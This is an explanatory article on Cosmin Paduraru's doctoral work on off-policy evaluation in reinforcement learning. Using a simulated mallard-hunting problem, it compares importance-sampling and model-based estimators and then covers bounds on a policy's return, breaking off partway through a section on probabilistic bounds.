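# Cosmin Paduraru's doctoral research on off-policy evaluation and its bearing on safe deployment

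## What problem did Paduraru's doctoral research address?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one way of making decisions would perform, using data from decisions made in a different way. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs choose actions step by step and receive numerical rewards for them. Cosmin Paduraru (spelled Păduraru in several papers) worked on the problem as a doctoral student at McGill University in Montreal, under the computer scientist Doina Precup, and completed a thesis on it in 2013.

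One of the test cases from those years was a simulated duck-hunting problem in *An Empirical Analysis of Off-policy Learning in Discrete MDPs* (Păduraru, Precup and colleagues, 2012). A wildlife manager has records of mallard numbers from years of light hunting and wants to know whether heavier hunting would let hunters take more birds over the coming decades or would deplete the population. The direct way to find out is to allow heavier hunting and count the birds, but that takes decades and puts the population at risk. Off-policy evaluation tries to answer the question from the existing records.

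### The hunting problem as a Markov decision process

The 2012 paper treats the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. For the mallards, each step is a year. The state is the number of adult birds and the number of ponds, both in millions. The action is the proportion of birds that hunters take that year, and the reward is the number of birds they bring in. If the population is seven million, what happens next depends on that number, the ponds and this year's hunting, but not on how the population reached seven million.

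The year-to-year equations come from a model that D. R. Anderson built from real population data and published in *Ecology* in 1975. Rainfall is the random element, and it helps determine the number of ponds. Hunting sharply reduces the birds' survival. Without it, 63% of adults survive to the next year, but if hunters take 30% of the birds, about 15% do, according to Anderson's formula.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A light-hunting policy might forbid hunting with probability 0.8 and allow the 30% harvest with probability 0.2, whatever the state of the population. Here light hunting is the behaviour policy, the policy used to collect the data, and heavier hunting is the target policy, the policy the manager wants to evaluate.

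To compare the two, the manager needs a single number for each. The return is the sum of the rewards in one run, so here the total catch over some stretch of years, and the number of steps over which rewards count is the horizon. Because rain and the policy's own randomness make every run different, the comparison uses the value, which is the return's expectation under a policy. For a policy π, a starting state s and a horizon k, Păduraru and colleagues write the value as a recursion:

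Vₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [ R(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to state s′. The value of a state is this year's expected catch plus the expected value of the next state over one year fewer. The count starts at zero, so V₀ is the expected catch for a single year. In matrix form, the recursion expands to the sum of (πP)ʲπR for j from 0 to k. Each factor of πP moves the population forward one year under the policy, and πR gives the expected catch in the year reached.

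A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the recursion. Each year the population is plentiful or scarce, and the manager opens or closes the season. Opening the season in a plentiful year yields 9 units of birds and leaves the population scarce the next year. Opening it in a scarce year yields nothing, and the population stays scarce. Closing the season also yields nothing, but a plentiful population stays plentiful and a scarce one recovers with probability 0.5. Light hunting means opening the season with probability 0.2, and heavy hunting means opening it with probability 0.8.

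Over one year, starting from plenty, heavy hunting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Over two years it is worth those 7.2 plus the 0.2 chance that the season stayed closed and a second plentiful year follows, which adds 0.2 × 7.2 and makes 8.64. Carrying on in the same way gives these values:

| Years counted | Light hunting | Heavy hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 7.0 | 11.1 |
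| 10 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| 15 | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| 50 | 61.0 | 47.1 |

Heavy hunting does better over every horizon up to fifteen years and worse over every longer one. A manager who tried it for ten years and judged it by the catch would pick the wrong policy for fifty years. Păduraru and colleagues report that the horizon also affected how policies ranked in their experiments, and they call it crucial to assess values over longer horizons.

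### Why the records cannot simply be averaged

So far, we have assumed that the manager knows the transition probabilities and the rewards. Usually nobody knows these, and the manager has only a record of states, actions and catches. If the record was made under light hunting, the average catch estimates how well light hunting performs. Precup, Sutton and colleagues (2005), in *Off-policy Learning with Recognizers*, illustrated the distinction between on-policy and off-policy problems with a simple case, a list of actions with one outcome each. Averaging the outcomes solves the on-policy problem, which is to estimate the mean outcome under the old way of choosing actions. The off-policy problem is to use the same data to estimate what the mean would have been if someone had chosen the actions differently.

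In the toy model, light hunting averages 1.2 units a year over a long record. That average doesn't predict the yield from heavy hunting, which opens the season four times as often. An obvious fix is to adjust for the difference in actions. The population is plentiful in two thirds of the years on record, so the average open season brought in 6 units. Heavy hunting opens the season in four years out of five, so the adjusted estimate is 4.8 units a year.

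The true long-run figure is 0.8. The repaired estimate is six times too high because it uses the catch per open season from a population that light hunting had kept healthy. Under heavy hunting, the birds are plentiful in only one year out of nine. A policy changes the actions, which change the states, which change what the next action brings in. Any method that corrects for the actions but not the states will make this error, and the error grows with the difference between the two policies. In the mallard simulation too, heavier hunting leads mostly to low population numbers, which light hunting seldom produces.

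Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would reach. The estimators in the 2012 paper that reweight the recorded data formally require a minimum level of coverage. If the target policy π might take an action in a given state, the behaviour policy b must have had some chance of taking it there too, so π(a|s) > 0 must imply b(a|s) > 0. If the season had never opened in a scarce year under light hunting, the data would contain no information about what happens when it does, and the manager would have to rely on an assumption.

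Meeting the formal minimum does not guarantee a reliable forecast, though. Suppose the toy record covers thirty years. About ten of them will be scarce years, and the season will have been open in about two of those ten. Under heavy hunting, roughly seven years in ten would be scarce years with an open season, so most of the forecast would depend on those two observations.

### Why not run the policy and see?

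Păduraru and colleagues say that the ideal way to evaluate a policy is to run it and observe its return, but they give practical reasons for using existing data instead. Data may be expensive or rare. There may also be many policies to evaluate, and each field trial tests only one, while a single set of records can be used to evaluate them all. In natural resource management, the horizons of interest may span decades, so a trial could be unrealistic as well as expensive. Managers in that field may instead have data from an existing policy, or from several known policies used in different regions or periods.

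The paper lists applications in energy systems, robotics, clinical studies and tax collection. The clinical example is work on adaptive neurostimulation for epilepsy by Joelle Pineau, a co-author of the paper and Paduraru's second supervisor, and her colleagues. The paper cites this work as one of several existing uses of off-policy learning. It does not make the obvious argument that a doctor would want an estimate before switching a patient's treatment.

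The paper set out to compare methods for off-policy evaluation. Several existed by 2012, but little work had gone into finding out which was best. Earlier comparisons had dealt with contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision. The averaging manager fails because actions change later states, and a one-decision problem has no later states to change.

The same practical obstacle makes it hard to test the methods themselves. To check an estimate of a policy's value, a researcher needs the true value, and outside a simulation the only way to learn it is to run the policy, which is infeasible. Păduraru and colleagues therefore tested their methods on simulated problems, where they could compute the true value. They acknowledge this limitation and say that experiments with real data would make the analysis more compelling.

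The paper argues from cost and feasibility rather than safety, and it is not presented as safety research. It comes closest to safety in its simulation, which divides the states where the bird population is close to zero more finely than the rest because they are "particularly important". But the reward counts only birds harvested, so a population collapse lowers a policy's value only by reducing later harvests. Someone who cared about the mallards for their own sake would have to write a different reward, and off-policy evaluation would then estimate a policy's value under that reward.

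*More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018), which cites Paduraru's thesis among earlier work on the problem, addresses the same task but gives a different motive. It opens with the warning that deploying a policy without an accurate estimate of its performance "could be costly, unethical, or even illegal". Unlike the thesis, it treats the estimate as something a person might owe to those whom the policy affects.

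### The doctoral work and what came before and after it

Paduraru worked on the problem before the doctorate, co-writing the 2005 paper with Precup and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, while a student at the University of Alberta. The paper starts from the aim of learning about many ways of behaving from the same stream of experience, even though a learner can follow only one at a time.

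Precup and colleagues addressed a problem that recurs throughout the later work. Importance sampling, a standard correction, reweights the data by how much more likely the target policy was than the behaviour policy to take the recorded actions. If the behaviour policy rarely took an action that the target policy favours, the weight becomes enormous, and a few data points dominate the rest. Precup and colleagues avoided this by specifying a set of acceptable actions, using a filter they called a recognizer, instead of fixing a target policy in advance. The target policy is then the behaviour policy restricted to that set.

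They proved that, among all policies confined to the acceptable actions, this one minimises the variance of the importance-sampling weights for a single step. That variance is 1/μ − 1, where μ is the probability that the behaviour policy picks an acceptable action. It is 1 if the behaviour policy does so half the time, and 19 if it does so one time in twenty. The data therefore become less informative about the new policy as its overlap with the old one shrinks. The duck manager cannot avoid this problem by choosing a policy closer to the old one, because the manager needs to evaluate the heavier hunting quota itself.

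Paduraru's master's thesis at Alberta, *Planning with approximate and learned models of Markov Decision Processes* (Păduraru, 2007), already dealt with models learned from data. Learning a model is one of the approaches to off-policy evaluation that the 2012 paper compares. Paduraru began the doctorate at McGill also in 2007.

Two papers came out of the doctoral period, both at the European Workshop on Reinforcement Learning. *A Framework for Computing Bounds for the Return of a Policy* (Păduraru, Precup and Pineau, 2012), from the 2011 workshop, computes limits on a policy's return, where the other work computes a single estimate. The second paper is the 2012 comparison with the mallards. The thesis, *Off-policy evaluation in Markov decision processes* (Paduraru, 2013), came a year later. Its catalogue record gives the opening of the abstract, which names MDPs as the setting and policy evaluation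 as one of the key problems that arise in them. This account of the doctoral research rests on the two workshop papers, not on the text of the thesis.

After leaving McGill's computer science school, Paduraru worked as a postdoctoral researcher in mining engineering, also at McGill. Paduraru then joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to work on applied reinforcement learning and the control of physical systems. Paduraru's page on dblp, a public computer science bibliography, has no entries between the 2012 comparison and 2018. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, the 2018 entry, is the first title on the list to contain the word "safe".

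## How can a policy be valued from another policy's data, and which method erred least?

A manager who has only light-hunting records can estimate the value of heavy hunting by reweighting the records to resemble what heavy hunting would have produced. The manager can also fit transition probabilities and rewards to the records and compute the value of heavy hunting in the fitted model. Păduraru and colleagues compared four reweighting estimators with one model-based estimator. Normalised per-step importance sampling, which they introduced, had the smallest error in nearly every setting. The one exception depended on how the model-based estimator filled gaps in the data.

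### The five estimators

Per-trajectory importance sampling works on whole runs. Take every recorded run of the required length that starts in state s, and write Gᵢ for the return of run i. The weight of the run is the product, over its steps j, of the target policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's:

wᵢ = Πⱼ π(aᵢⱼ|sᵢⱼ) / b(aᵢⱼ|sᵢⱼ)

The transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the manager doesn't need to know them. With n runs, the two versions of the estimate are:

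Plain: V̂(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

Normalised: V̂(s) = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Both versions predate the 2012 comparison. In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) explained why normalising usually helps. An improbable run gets a very large weight, but the same weight enters the denominator, which reduces its effect. They also noticed that a trajectory weight includes unnecessary ratios, since the catch in year three cannot depend on the hunting in year ten. Their "per-decision" estimator therefore weights each reward only by the ratios up to the time it is received.

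The per-step estimators of Păduraru and colleagues go further and never form a weight for a run at all. They work back from the end of the horizon, one state at a time:

V̂ₖ(s) = (1/n(s)) Σₐ [π(a|s)/b(a|s)] Σᵢ [rᵢ + V̂ₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ)]

Here n(s) is the number of recorded visits to s. The inner sum covers the visits on which the behaviour policy took action a, each with its reward rᵢ and next state s′ᵢ. The normalised version divides by Σₐ n(s,a)·π(a|s)/b(a|s) instead of n(s), where n(s,a) is the number of visits with action a. Because the next state depends only on the current state and action, these estimators can join transitions from different decades.

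The model-based estimator takes R̂(s,a), the average recorded reward for action a in state s, and P̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′)/n(s,a), the share of those visits that led to s′. It then puts them into the exact recursion for the value:

V̂ₖ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · [R̂(s,a) + Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) · V̂ₖ₋₁(s′)]

The behaviour policy's probabilities appear nowhere in this formula, which makes it look like a different kind of method. It isn't. The bracket is just the average of rᵢ + V̂ₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ) over the visits with action a, so the whole expression equals

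V̂ₖ(s) = (1/n(s)) Σₐ [π(a|s)/b̂(a|s)] Σᵢ [rᵢ + V̂ₖ₋₁(s′ᵢ)], with b̂(a|s) = n(s,a)/n(s)

This is the plain per-step formula, with the frequency of each action in the data in place of the behaviour policy's true probability.

An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the datasets that might have arisen equals the true value, and consistent if it converges to the true value as data accumulate. All five estimators are consistent, but only plain per-trajectory weighting is unbiased. Normalising introduces bias because it divides by a random quantity. The per-step and model-based recursions are biased because they reuse the same records at successive steps, so errors at one step are correlated with errors at the next. An estimator's typical error is usually measured by the square root of its mean squared error, and mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Accepting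 a small bias can therefore reduce the typical error if it greatly reduces the variance.

### One decision, ten records

The difference between the estimators is easier to see in a problem with a single decision, where the per-trajectory and per-step versions coincide, leaving three estimators. Suppose the behaviour policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the target policy reverses these probabilities. A always gives a reward of 0.2 and B always gives 0.6. The target policy therefore has an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52. Each record of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each record of B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

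Ten records contain eight As and two Bs on average, but the split often differs. With nine As and one B, the weighted rewards add up to 9 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6 = 2.85. The plain estimate divides this by ten and gives 0.285. The normalised estimate divides it by the sum of the weights, 6.25, and gives 0.456. The model-based estimator gives the correct value, 0.52, because the records show the reward for both A and B.

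| Records | Plain | Normalised | Model-based (default 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 A, 3 B | 0.755 | 0.549 | 0.52 |
| 8 A, 2 B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.52 |
| 10 A, no B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Plain weighting uses the behaviour policy's probability of picking B, but the correction should depend on how often it actually picked B. With nine As and one B, plain weighting in effect gives A a probability of 0.225 under the target policy and B a probability of 0.4, so more than a third of the probability is missing. Normalising rescales these to 0.36 and 0.64. Weighting by the observed frequencies gives the target policy's actual probabilities, 0.2 and 0.8.

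Hanna, Niekum and Stone (*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, 2018) found the same benefit in problems with many steps, where weights based on a behaviour policy estimated from the same data often gave a lower mean squared error than weights based on the true one. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, 2025) proved that, for trajectory weights, using the estimated policy lowers the variance in large samples but adds bias in small ones.

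The bottom row of the table shows the source of that bias. The data contain no B, so the model-based estimator needs a default reward for it, and with a default of 0 the estimate falls to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This happens in about 11% of ten-record datasets. Across all ten-record datasets, the root mean squared error is 0.30 for the plain estimator, 0.16 for the model-based one and 0.11 for the normalised one. With fifty records, B is almost never missing, and the errors are 0.13, 0.002 and 0.027, respectively. The normalised estimator therefore has the lowest error with ten records, and the model-based one has the lowest with fifty.

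Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2015), in *Toward Minimax Off-policy Value Estimation*, showed that this pattern is common in one-decision problems. In their simulation with ten actions, normalised weighting could be the most accurate on small samples, but the model-based estimator overtook it as the sample grew. They proved that the model-based estimator's error approaches the best achievable as the sample size increases, while the error of either form of importance sampling need not. They also built test problems from six months of search-engine logs, treating each page of results as an action and a click as the reward. For the query "facebook", normalised weighting did very well on small samples and stayed competitive on large ones. For "gmail", it never reached the best achievable error.

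### Why trajectory weights fail over long horizons

The mallard experiment uses the same probabilities as the example, with A as a closed season and B as an open one. Under light hunting, the weight for one year averages 1, but its square averages 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. The weights for different years are independent here because neither policy depends on the state, so the squared weight of a 20-year run averages 3.25²⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁰.

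A typical 20-year run under light hunting has four open seasons and sixteen closed ones, so its weight is about 0.00000006. The weights must average 1, so a few extremely rare runs must have enormous weights. A run with twenty open seasons has a weight of about a trillion and a probability of about one in a hundred trillion. Any dataset of realistic size will almost certainly lack the runs that contribute most to the average, so the plain estimate will usually be far too low. If the dataset does include such a run, the estimate will be far too high.

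Plain per-step weighting avoids the long product but has a similar weakness. In the ten-record example, the probabilities it effectively assigned to the two actions added up to 0.625, and with three Bs they would have added up to 1.375. These errors compound in a recursion. If a population stayed in one such state for 20 steps, the estimate would shrink by a factor of about 12,000 in the first case and grow by a factor of about 580 in the second. Normalising makes the probabilities add up to 1 in every state that has data.

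Păduraru and colleagues saw both failures in simulation. They used a milder target policy, which calls for light hunting when birds or ponds are scarce and heavy hunting otherwise, so it matches light hunting in part of the state space. Even so, with 500 records, the standard deviations of both plain estimators became very large once the horizon exceeded a few steps, and the researchers dropped both from the rest of the comparison.

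### The mallard experiment

The simulation divided the population and pond numbers into 64 states. Păduraru and colleagues generated 10 million transitions from Anderson's equations, fitted a 64-state MDP to them and treated that MDP as the real world, so that they had a true value to compare against. The behaviour policy was always light hunting. Each dataset was one unbroken run starting from seven million birds and 1.5 million ponds, and most results are averages over 1,000 datasets.

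For the state-dependent policy, the datasets held up to 10,000 records and the horizon was 20 years. Normalised per-step weighting had the lowest error, followed by the model-based estimator and then normalised per-trajectory weighting. The heavy-hunting policy was much harder to evaluate, and errors fell so slowly with more data that the comparison needed up to 500,000 records. Normalised per-trajectory weighting was again the worst, by a wider margin.

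In tests with 500 records and horizons of up to 100 years, every method's error grew with the horizon, but the ranking stayed the same. The normalised per-step estimate was on average so close to the true value that the two lines overlap in the published plot.

Each record in this problem covers one year of hunting, so even the 500-record datasets represent 500 years of observation. The experiment is good evidence about which estimator to prefer, but it gives a wildlife manager little reason to trust any of the estimators with a few decades of data.

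This ranking broadly agrees with one from 2000, when Precup and colleagues tested their estimators on 100 random MDPs. In one condition, the behaviour policy also reversed the target's 80/20 split. Plain trajectory weighting was slow and erratic in that study too. The best method overall was "tree backup", which doesn't use the behaviour policy's probabilities and which Păduraru and colleagues describe as equivalent, in expectation, to a model-based estimator. However, the 2000 study excluded from its averages any state-action pair that the data never visited, and such pairs determined which of the two leading methods erred less in 2012.

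### Actions missing from the data

The model-based estimator beat normalised per-step weighting only once, when the target policy was heavy hunting and the default reward for an untried action was 0. When Păduraru and colleagues changed the default to 10, the estimator did noticeably worse and lost its lead. Both tests used the same kind of records and target policy, and only the invented default differed.

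They attribute the good result to the depletion of the population. Heavy hunting leaves so few birds that the true catch is close to zero in most of the states it reaches, so a default of zero was nearly right. A default of 10 was far too high, since by Anderson's formula a 30% harvest from the starting state, young birds included, brings in only about 4 million. The estimator's accuracy therefore came partly from a lucky guess about states that the records barely covered. A manager with no independent knowledge of those states could not have known which default was better.

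For an untried action, the estimator has to assume a next state as well as a reward. Păduraru and colleagues assumed that the state stays the same. For heavy hunting this is optimistic, since a large harvest would normally shrink the population. In other problems it is pessimistic. Hanna (2019), in *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Off-policy and Simulated Data*, made the same assumption in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to climb out of a valley, and found that it biased the model-based estimates downwards.

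Normalised per-step weighting also has this problem. It needs a preset value for any state missing from the data. If the data include the state but lack one of the actions, the method shares out the missing action's probability among the actions that were tried. This is why it gave 0.2 for ten As and no B, treating B's reward as equal to A's. Suppose the mallard records contain a few years with hardly any birds, and the season was closed in all of them. The method would then value heavy hunting in that state as though the season stayed closed, with no catch that year and a recovering population afterwards. This could badly overstate the value of a policy that would wipe out the birds.

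In the one-decision example, changing the default from 0 to 0.2 would cut the model-based estimator's error on ten records from 0.16 to 0.105, slightly below normalised weighting's 0.11. The choice of default alone can therefore determine which method has the smaller error on small samples.

Păduraru and colleagues tested the effect of missing actions more directly on ten randomly generated MDPs, each with 20 states, and generated 1,000 datasets from each. The behaviour policy chose all actions with equal probability, while the target policy gave 60% to one action and split the rest evenly. With five actions and a 20-step horizon, the results resembled those for the mallards. Normalised per-step weighting did best, the model-based estimator had large errors on small datasets, and normalised per-trajectory weighting converged very slowly.

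They then varied the number of actions from 2 to 10. With 500 records, the bias of the model-based estimator rose steeply as actions were added, while normalised per-step weighting was much less affected. With 2,000 records, the number of actions affected all the methods similarly. The results differ because the smaller data set is more likely to leave some combinations of state and action without records. Twenty states and ten actions make 200 combinations. If the records were spread evenly at random, about 8% of the combinations would have none with 500 records, compared with less than one in 10,000 with 2,000 records.

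Li and colleagues found the same dependence in one-decision problems with 50 to 1,000 actions, where the model-based estimator's scaled error began to fall only once there were roughly half as many records as actions. They also proved that every estimator has a substantial worst-case error if the target policy favours actions that the data probably lack. But they point out that anyone with the data can easily find these gaps by listing the actions that never occur. For the mallards, the manager could list the states in which the season never opened and work out how often the heavy-hunting policy would open it there.

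### How far the ranking carries over

The 2012 comparison relied on simulation and covered only discrete problems. Păduraru and colleagues could not give a formula for the error of the weighted estimators over more than one step, and they expected one to be hard to find.

Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, later analysed a model-based estimator for problems with finitely many states and actions. They proved that, in the limit of large data, its mean squared error matches the lower bound for any method. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, compare how error bounds grow with the horizon H. The bound can grow exponentially for trajectory weights, but it grows as H³ for an estimator with the same form as plain per-step weighting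 and as H² for the model-based estimator.

The amount of data explains why this seems to contradict the 2012 result, in which the model-based estimator usually came second and plain per-step weighting was unusable. The theorem of Yin and Wang requires enough records to cover every combination of state and action, which the 2012 datasets often lacked. Yin and Wang's estimator sets untried combinations to zero, as the 2012 one did by default for rewards. The theory gives good reason to prefer the model-based estimator once the records cover every combination. Before then, the experiments support using normalised per-step weighting, for which neither analysis gives an error formula.

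The importance-sampling estimators also require a fixed and known behaviour policy. If the manager must estimate it from the same records, plain per-step weighting becomes the model-based estimator, as the identity above shows. For one-decision problems, *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that not knowing the behaviour policy increases the error in the worst case, and that the increase grows with the number of actions the target policy uses. The behaviour policy's true action probabilities are thus most useful when some actions are rare or absent from the data, although estimated probabilities do better when records are plentiful.

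The mallard test is also limited because its true values came from the 64-state model itself, in which the next state depended only on the current state and action. A real mallard population is more complex than that model. If the recorded state omits something important, such as disease or the birds' ages, the per-step and model-based estimators acquire a bias that more data won't remove. Yin and colleagues include this bias as an extra term in their error comparison for both kinds of estimator, but not for trajectory weights, which don't rely on the recorded state in the same way.

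Păduraru and colleagues advise that plain per-trajectory weighting may be better for short horizons because it is unbiased. They have in mind medicine, where trials with two or three stages of treatment are common and researchers often use trajectory weights. With the mallard policies, the average squared weight is about 11 after two steps and 34 after three, and both could be manageable in a trial of moderate size. Medical researchers also tend to include past treatments in the state, so patients never return to an earlier state and the per-step methods have less data to pool.

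## Can data guarantee that a policy's return will not fall below a given level?

Data can guarantee a minimum return only when combined with an assumption. Each estimator in the 2012 comparison gives a single number for a policy's value, which may be too high or too low. A lower bound is a level that the policy's performance should not fall below. Some lower bounds are certain if an assumption about the system is true, such as that similar states have similar consequences. Others hold with a stated probability. A 95% bound comes from a procedure that sets the bound too high for at most one dataset in twenty, and it relies mainly on assumptions about how the data were generated.

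### Chaining separate records together

Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues showed in *Inferring bounds on the performance of a control policy* how to compute a bound on a policy's return for deterministic systems, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Part of the motivation was medical. Fonteneau notes in *Contributions to Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that medical applications demand strong guarantees about treatments, which methods for learning policies from a fixed dataset usually don't provide.

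The method builds an artificial run of the target policy, so it doesn't need a recorded one. It takes a record that begins near the starting state, then a record that begins near where that one ended, and so on up to the horizon. The sum of the rewards on these records is a rough estimate of the return. Each jump between records introduces an error, so the method subtracts a penalty large enough to cover it.

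The penalty depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast something can change. If the reward's constant is 2, moving the state by 0.1 changes the reward by at most 0.2. The analyst needs such a constant for the reward (L_ρ), the next state (L_f) and the policy's choice of action (L_h). With horizon T and true return J, the bound is:

J ≥ Σₜ [rₜ − L(T−t) · δₜ], for t from 0 to T−1

L(N) = L_ρ · (1 + q + q² + … + qᴺ⁻¹), with q = L_f(1 + L_h)

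Here rₜ is the reward in the record used at step t. The gap δₜ is the distance from the end of the previous record to the start of this one, plus the distance between the recorded action and the one the policy would have taken. L(N) limits how much a gap can alter the rewards of the N remaining steps. An early gap lowers the guaranteed return more because it can shift every later state.

Suppose the state is a single number that falls by 1 at each step under the policy's only action, and the reward equals the state. From a state of 10, the true return over three steps is 10 + 9 + 8 = 27. The analyst doesn't know these rules, but does know that L_ρ = 1, L_f = 1 and L_h = 0. Three records with the right action are available:

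| Step | Record starts at | Reward | Record ends at | Gap | L(T−t) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

The rewards add up to 26.3 and the penalties to 1.1, so the return is at least 25.2. Adding the penalties instead gives an upper bound of 27.4.

Any chain of records gives a valid lower bound on the policy's return, so the analyst looks for the chain that gives the highest bound. With 500 records and 20 steps there are about 10⁵⁴ chains, but an algorithm by Fonteneau and colleagues finds the best one in about five million comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the horizon and the square of the number of records. Adding records never lowers the best bound. Fonteneau also proved that the gap between this bound and the true return is at most a constant times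 the largest distance from any possible state and action to the nearest record, so the bound's usefulness depends on how well the records cover the possible states and actions.

The horizon matters just as much. If q is 0.9, a gap at the start of a 20-step run lowers the bound by at most 8.8 times L_ρ per unit of distance. If q is 1.5, the reduction is about 6,650 times L_ρ per unit, and even a tiny gap can make the bound useless.

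If the Lipschitz constants are too small, the bound can be false. With L_ρ set to 0.1 in the example, the interval would run from 26.19 to 26.41 and miss the true return of 27. The records would show that 0.1 is too small, because rewards of 9.8 and 8.9 at states 0.9 apart require a constant of at least 1. But they would not show a sharp drop in the reward at states between the recorded ones. Fonteneau concedes that the Lipschitz assumptions are restrictive and that it may be hard to tell whether a real system satisfies them.

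### Dividing the state space into regions

The 2011 workshop paper by Păduraru and colleagues generalises this approach. Its framework applies to Markov decision processes with continuous states and a finite horizon, and it requires limits on where each transition can lead. These limits can come from prior knowledge, alone or combined with data. The framework divides the state space into regions and computes a lower and an upper bound on the return for each region, working backwards from the last step.

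This example uses invented numbers and a simple recursion instead of the paper's equations. Each step earns between 0.8 and 1 in region A, between 0.4 and 0.6 in B, and between 0 and 0.1 in C. A leads to A or B, B leads to B or C, and C leads only to C. The lower bound on a region's return is its lowest reward plus the smallest lower bound, with one fewer step remaining, among the regions it can lead to. The upper bound uses the highest reward and the largest upper bound.

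| Steps left | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8–1 | 0.4–0.6 | 0–0.1 |
| 2 | 1.2–2 | 0.4–1.2 | 0–0.2 |
| 3 | 1.2–3 | 0.4–1.8 | 0–0.3 |

Over three steps, the worst run from A passes through B to C and may earn nothing on the last step, while the best run stays in A. The width of the interval for A grows from 0.2 after one step to 1.8 after three because the recursion uses the worst case at every step for the lower bound and the best case for the upper bound. Better knowledge of the transitions would narrow the interval. For example, showing that the policy never leaves A would raise the lower bound from 1.2 to 2.4.

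Păduraru and colleagues report that their framework gives the bounds of Fonteneau and colleagues as a special case, in which Lipschitz continuity limits the immediate rewards and the regions take a particular form. They also report that other choices give better bounds. Direct knowledge of the rewards is one possible source of improvement. If rewards cannot be negative, the return cannot be either, but a large gap penalty can still push the Fonteneau bound below zero. Using a region's known reward range avoids this.

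The bounds in the illustration apply to every run, not just to the average, but they fail if the assumed transitions are wrong. If A could lead straight to C, a three-step run might earn as little as 0.8. This move could be possible even if it never appears in the records. After 300 independent transitions from A with none to C, the probability of moving to C could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

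Dividing up a continuous space can also introduce errors. Control engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find the states from which a system could end up in danger, and they often compute it on a grid. *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2025) shows that ignoring the grid's approximation error can lead to unsafe states being labelled safe. To address this, it computes lower and upper bounds on the value, as the 2011 framework does.

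### Can the data supply the Lipschitz constant?

In *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2020) extended Lipschitz bounds to runs with no fixed end. They discount a reward t steps ahead by a factor of γᵗ, where γ is below 1. They assume that a single constant, η, limits how fast the target policy's total discounted reward can change with the starting state and action.

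To find the upper bound, the algorithm gives each record a ceiling on the return. To get the ceiling at any other point, it adds η times the distance to each record to that record's ceiling, then takes the lowest result. It then replaces each record's ceiling with the record's reward plus γ times the average ceiling at the next state, weighted by the target policy's action probabilities. It repeats these steps, and with suitable starting values the ceilings never rise, so the analyst can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. Lower bounds work the same way, with floors that rise. The method doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities or independent records, but it assumes deterministic transitions and rewards.

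The interval is at most 2ηε/(1−γ) wide, where ε is the largest distance from any possible state and action to the nearest record. In the researchers' simplest test, η was 2 and γ was 0.95, so an ε of 0.01 would guarantee a width of at most 0.8. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many records in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six.

They also tested the method on a simulator of HIV treatment with six patient measurements and four possible actions. They set γ to 0.75 to keep the Lipschitz constant reasonable, and used an η of 40. The bounds tightened as the data grew. But at that discount, a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than 6% of its size, so the bounds give little information about a treatment's long-term effects.

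Tang and colleagues proved that data cannot put an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant η. If more than one Lipschitz function fits the records, others that fit equally well can be arbitrarily steep. The researchers therefore estimate η from the largest changes in the records, which tends to underestimate it, and then check the estimate. If the upper bound falls below the lower bound at any record, the estimate must be too low, so they raise it by 10% and start again. Their first estimate usually passed, but passing shows only that some function with that constant fits the data, and the true function may be steeper.

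### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

Probabilistic bounds can do without some of this knowledge. *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Milani Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári, 2012) uses a prior distribution to bring in knowledge of the problem, but its bounds hold even if that prior is wrong. Pineau also co-wrote the 2011 framework.

Importance sampling offers another route. Weighted returns from independent runs average out to the target policy's value, so a general result about averages can turn them into a bound. One such result is Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent quantities all lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

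true mean ≥ sample mean − b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

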